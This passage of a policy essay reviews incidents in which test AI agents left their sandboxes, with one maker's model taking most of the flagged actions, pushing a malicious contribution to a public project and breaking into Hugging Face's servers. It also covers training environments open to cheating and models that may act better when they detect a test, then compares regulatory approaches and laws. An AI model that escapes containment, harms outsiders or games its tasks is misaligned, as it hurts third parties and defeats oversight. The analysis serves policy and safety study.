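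The agents had open access because of decisions AISI made, not because a sandbox failed or someone misunderstood the network settings. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

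AISI's figures also differed widely by model. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is imperfect because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Errors in some prompts also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts too.

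AISI responded to its alert much faster than OpenAI had to its June 27 alert. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Both organizations learned of the problem through general security monitoring and differed mainly in what staff did next. AISI's responders had an easier decision because they quickly found a malicious contribution to a public project, while the activity OpenAI saw in June appeared to be confined to its own network. AISI's alert also came late, three days after the behavior started on July 25.

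AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task is solvable. Staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

### How far better security can go

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will search harder for security holes. Cotra wants minimum standards that apply to every developer and ensure that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

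Cotra's prediction is informed, but it isn't a finding of the investigation, which didn't cover safeguards. OpenAI's experience in July supports it, since the rebuilt package service kept agents off the internet for only about a day after the tests resumed. Anthropic's incidents are evidence against it, because its models used basic techniques over a connection that should have been closed, and ordinary isolation would have protected the victims. The prediction is therefore most convincing for environments where agents can reach complicated services. Removing a service leaves fewer flaws to find, however capable the next model is. But developers can't remove everything, because some tests need realistic networks and most useful agents need real access.

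Cotra's proposal also doesn't fit neatly under either rules or architecture, because it would use rules for companies to change how they train models. Training itself has organizational weak points. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Its automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left those environments in use.

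## What the law should target: management, design or results

Cotra calls for minimum standards but doesn't specify what they should contain. A law could require developers to plan for their risks, to build certain safeguards into their products, or to keep harm below a set level. So far, legislators have mostly required plans. The evidence that planning rules work comes from factories and food plants, where inspectors had trouble telling good plans from bad ones.

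### Plans, features and results

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires a company to identify its hazards and plan for them, but lets it choose the measures. A design standard, which they call technology-based regulation, requires a specific technical feature or step. A performance standard requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. To protect workers from a toxic gas, for example, a law could require a factory to write a plan for reducing exposure, install a particular ventilation hood, or keep the gas below a certain concentration.

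The best choice depends largely on what a regulator can find out at reasonable cost.

| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure the harm cheaply** | Design or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **The regulator can't measure the harm cheaply** | Design standard | Management-based regulation |

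AI agents seem to belong in the bottom right cell. They do very different jobs, their models change every few months, and many of their failures never become public. Tests could make the harm easier to measure, but rare failures take many runs to rule out. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure (3/3,000 = 0.001) to show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes the wrong data in fewer than one task in 1,000. Even that result could mislead if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

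But Coglianese and Lazer also point out that parts of a regulatory problem can call for different instruments. Agents vary, but the access keys, deletion commands, stop buttons and logs around them work much the same way whether an agent repairs software or books rental cars. A regulator could set a design standard for those controls and require a plan for the rest. The US Department of Agriculture already combines instruments by requiring meat plants to write their own safety plans and also meet limits on salmonella.

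The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes a later scheme, from a committee of the US National Academies, with four types instead of three. The added type holds a company responsible for the final outcome without setting intermediate targets, as a general duty to avoid accidents does. Liability for damage works similarly. If a company had to pay for every database its agent wrongly deleted, it would have a reason to find its own safeguards. Contracts currently weaken that incentive, because the business terms that Hua and colleagues examined capped most claims at a year's fees.

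### What planning rules achieved in factories and food plants

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Manufacturers had to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the states didn't dictate the methods or the size of the reduction. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare those under the planning laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more, and they were more likely to change their processes to produce less toxic waste.

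The comparison subtracts the change in releases in states without planning laws from the change in states with them. If, hypothetically, releases had fallen by 40% in states with the laws and by 30% in the others, the comparison would attribute 10 percentage points of the drop to the laws. This removes the effect of a national trend, such as a recession, but not of something that happened mainly in the 14 states with the laws. Legislators there chose to act, and may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. Plants also reported their own releases, and a pound of a mild chemical counted as much as a pound of a dangerous one.

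In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) raise two more problems with this kind of research. Chemicals covered by the federal Clean Air Act make up about half of all reported releases by weight, so a study can credit a state program with reductions that a federal rule caused. Information also spreads within industries. If a plant in Ohio copies an idea from a plant in Massachusetts, the comparison group improves too, and the estimate of the program's effect is too low.

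Bui and Kapon studied nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution prevention programs reduced average releases by 11% to 15%. Their study doesn't retest Bennear's result, because most of the programs offered technical help, grants or awards and didn't require a plan. It is still useful for AI because it found that filing fees and penalties for failing to report changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

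Food safety has a longer record of what happens when regulators have to judge plans. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food processor must identify where contamination could occur, choose where to control it, set a limit at each of those points and record whether the limit is met. After the USDA introduced the system in meat plants in the late 1990s, salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

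Yet when the USDA examined 47 meat plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete. An imperfect plan may still be much better than none, but the USDA had introduced its salmonella limits at about the same time. That performance standard may explain some of the improvement, and the before-and-after figures can't separate the two effects.

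Inspectors struggled with both the number of plans and their content. The Food and Drug Administration visited seafood processors once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half the visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. USDA staff were in the meat plants all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. Two of the USDA's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plans.

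Coglianese and Lazer point out that planning rules are attractive because a company knows its own hazards better than an inspector does, but that the same knowledge lets the company leave out of its plan a hazard the inspector would not find. AI developers have an unusually large advantage of this kind, because they hold the transcripts, the unreleased models and the results of their own monitoring.

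Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can produce real improvements but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the "mainstay" of environmental protection. A planning rule gives committed and reluctant managers the same freedom. Coglianese and Nash describe Robert Kagan's study of paper mills, in which managers ranged from "true believers", who went beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties.

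### The case for leashes

Coglianese later applied the idea from his article with Lazer to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that management-based regulation should be the main approach to AI risk. A highway guardrail works because engineers know where the road runs, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to know in advance where to put the barriers.

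Their example of a fixed rule that fails is a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may prevent developers from finding and correcting the problem. Strict rules can also block useful discoveries. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end. A company would have to document what its system is for, look for possible failures and harms, test for them, monitor the system in use and keep revising its plan. The duties would be stricter for more dangerous uses and for systems that had already caused trouble. In the strictest cases, a regulator might have to approve the plan.

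Coglianese and Crum still accept fixed rules where the problem and its remedy are both clear, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who asks how to harm themselves. They also warn that companies will "go through the motions" unless somebody audits them.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows a weakness in their leash metaphor. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but failed to classify her correctly. The person hired to take over in an emergency was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest, plausibly, that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. But the car already had a person supervising it, and she didn't intervene in time. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude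 Code were in a similar position. Human oversight is more convincing for decisions that take days, such as what access an agent should have, than for those that take seconds.

### The case for required features

The Therac-25 case is a strong argument for design standards. A law that required only a written safety analysis might well have accepted AECL's analysis, which left out programming errors. Patients got better protection when the FDA insisted on a specific feature, a hardware interlock on the turntable.

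A required feature is also easier to inspect than a plan. An inspector can test in a few minutes whether a deleted database remains recoverable for 48 hours, without understanding the model that requested the deletion or the company that deployed it. The requirement also works on Kagan's laggards, who would write the weakest plan they could get away with if the law required only a plan.

Legislators might require the wrong feature. A 2025 law requiring human approval for every command an agent runs would have seemed sensible at the time, but by 2026 it would have locked in a safeguard that blocked far fewer dangerous commands than Claude Code's automatic check. Companies might also assume that the required features are all they need.

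Features that don't depend on how well a person or a model judges an action should stay useful longer. They include access keys that can be issued without permission to delete, a delay before data is permanently deleted, a stop command that acts on the harness, and logs that the agent can't alter. A law could also allow substitutes. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on food safety plans describes measures the agency is likely to accept and lets processors use others if they can show scientifically that the alternatives are equally safe.

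### What current law requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in some regulated products.

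| Law | What it mainly targets | Who bears the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | Management | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Design | Provider, with a staffing duty for the deployer | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results, with no fixed figures | Provider | Same dates |
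| AI Act, Article 17: quality management | Management | Provider | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models | Management | Model developer | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Design and management | Manufacturer of software or a connected device | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
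| California's SB 53 | Management and disclosure | Large developers of frontier models | January 1, 2026 |
| White House accord | Management, by voluntary commitment | Six companies | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported that the amendment postponing them, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026.

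Article 9 requires a "continuous iterative process" of identifying, evaluating and reducing risks, and Coglianese and Crum cite it as an example of a leash. It regulates management, but more specifically than that term suggests, because it also ranks the remedies in an order close to the hierarchy of controls. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

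Article 14 comes closest to a design standard. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by using a stop button or something similar to halt it in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping an agent halfway through a database migration can also do damage. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

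Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider can't tell from the text alone how many errors are too many. Article 17 is mostly organizational. It requires written policies and procedures, including a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

Makers of tools have fewer duties under the AI Act. A company that supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs, with an exception for most free and open-source tools. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to toolmakers more directly. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers must assess security risks and, where relevant to the product, supply secure default settings, control access, limit openings for attackers and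 record security-relevant activity. These design requirements are broad; for example, the law requires secure default settings but does not list them.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Massachusetts's planning law for toxic chemicals required companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. But SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors, for instance, but the law doesn't require an audit. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

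The White House accord dates from September 29, 2026. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, like those in CISA's security pledge, but six named companies with fixed deadlines are easier to hold to their commitments than 250 that made a general promise to try.

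### Which law would have protected PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion involved four companies. Anthropic developed the model, Cursor made the coding agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS used all three. Suppose every law in the table had been fully in force and all four companies did business in both California and the EU.

| Law | Who would have had a relevant duty | What it would have required |
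|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably nobody | General coding agents are not on the high-risk list |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Anthropic | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from its model |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Cursor | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorized changes to data |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Follow its own framework for catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Anthropic | An internal safety team and an outside auditor |

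Most of these duties fall on Anthropic, and they concern disasters far larger than a car rental company's lost bookings. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer because it requires manufacturers to protect data against changes the user hasn't authorized, which fits Crane's complaint well. Cursor could answer that its product worked as designed and that the key, which Crane had created, permitted the deletion. The law is also meant mainly to stop attackers, and no attacker was involved at PocketOS.

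The table has no row for Railway, even though Railway made the repair that protects every customer, a 48-hour delay before deletion. The Cyber Resilience Act covers an online service only when the service is part of a manufacturer's product, so it generally doesn't cover hosting sold by itself. Another EU law, NIS 2, requires cloud companies to manage security risks but exempts most small firms.

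The best fit may be a law that doesn't mention agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies that handle personal data, including those that store it for others, to secure it appropriately. Where appropriate, this includes the ability to restore access to the data promptly after a technical incident. Rental bookings contain personal data, so both PocketOS and Railway would have had this duty. For more than a day, Crane had only a three-month-old backup, which would be hard to defend under such a rule. The duty is a kind of performance standard because it lets the company choose between delayed deletion and separate backups. It applies whether an agent, an employee or a fire caused the data loss.

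### Whether the EU's rules reach a developer's own tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act therefore does not cover the tests behind the 2026 break-ins. Their reading of the text is reasonable, especially for the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

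The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the requirements. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were acting in the real world, but OpenAI had meant them to stay in a sandbox. If the developer's intention decides whether the exemption applies, a developer whose sandbox fails keeps it, while one that openly connects its agents to the internet may lose it.

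The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. The exemption is also harder to claim when the model being tested is already available to customers.

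The dispute may soon get a formal test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty by explicitly covering internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. This is still only a planning duty. California can require OpenAI to explain how it will contain its agents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to use two layers of network isolation.

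The European exemption makes sense for what happens inside the sandbox, because researchers need to study dangerous behavior without first proving that a model is safe. That is a much weaker reason to exempt the sandbox's containment, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

### What an outside review can establish

METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published on October 20, 2026, gives an idea of what the White House accord's auditors might achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

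METR's reasons were less reassuring than its verdict. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This difference is easy to miss in a one-word verdict, but it determines how long the verdict will hold. A working safeguard may still work on the next model, but a limit on ability disappears once a developer trains a more capable one.

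Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of that report couldn't have discovered this, which is a good argument for requiring outside review instead of relying on publication alone.

But METR couldn't establish that the models were safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Similarly, the USDA's inspectors could check that a plant followed its plan but not that the plan covered the right hazards. An auditor can confirm that a monitor was running, read the alerts and test the monitor with planted misbehavior, but no test yet shows what a model will do in every situation.

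Auditors who depend on the companies they inspect may also be less blunt than METR was, and under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors probably have an incentive to please their clients by enforcing the rules somewhat less strictly, and that the regulator then has to check both the company and its auditor.

### Which written duties can become software checks

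A company that has a legal duty still has to decide what its engineers should build. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for translating written requirements into controls, including checks that run just before an agent acts. Once a company has identified the goal behind a requirement, it breaks the requirement into seven parts. For the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, they are:

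- who acts: the purchasing agent
- the action: creating a purchase order
- what it affects: a vendor's record
- the condition: the vendor is on the approved list
- the decision: allow or refuse
- the evidence: a signed record of the decision
- the owner: the purchasing department

The last two parts address the organizational side. A check without an owner can go out of date unnoticed, and without a record nobody can later show that it ran.

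Koch then considers whether software can enforce the requirement in time. A check works best when the software can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, the decision needs little moral or social judgment, and the harm would be hard to undo. In Koch's example, the vendor rule easily meets these conditions, as does a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000. A rule that the agent should rank suppliers fairly does not meet them, because no program can settle what is fair in each case. Koch would handle fairness through the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

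Even a precise rule can lose some of its meaning when it is turned into a check. An agent that needs €9,000 of equipment could place two orders of €4,500, and a check that looks at one order at a time would allow both. Koch recognizes that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence and says that controls should be judged partly on whether they can detect this. Koch demonstrates the method on an imaginary company but doesn't measure whether it prevents mistakes.

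Koch's criteria can also be applied to the laws above.

| Legal duty | Can software enforce it as the agent acts? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A person can stop the system (AI Act, Article 14) | Yes, if the stop command acts on the harness | Notice that something is wrong |
| The system records events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | Yes | Read the records |
| Nobody changes data without the user's authorization (Cyber Resilience Act) | Partly: software can check a permission but not what the user meant | Grant narrow permissions and give clear requests |
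| The remaining risk is acceptable (AI Act, Article 9) | No | Judge the risk and answer for the decision |
| The developer follows its safety framework (SB 53) | Only where the framework sets a measurable trigger | Interpret the rest and decide when to stop |

The third row covers permitted actions taken on the wrong target, the most common kind of real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalog. Narrowing the agent's tools in advance is often the better remedy. Koch similarly argues that the purchasing agent's vendor list is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

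Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, build on this kind of translation and add a question that an auditor could use, which is whether each control a company needs is sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or "not yet demonstrated". Under the last label, a company can't count a monitoring product it has bought as a safeguard until it shows that the product works with this agent, on this task, through the connections the agent will use. They also recommend enforcing the most important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible, and keeping the agent's account of an action separate from the system's record of it. Their framework, like Koch's, has so far been tried only on an invented case, a retail bank.
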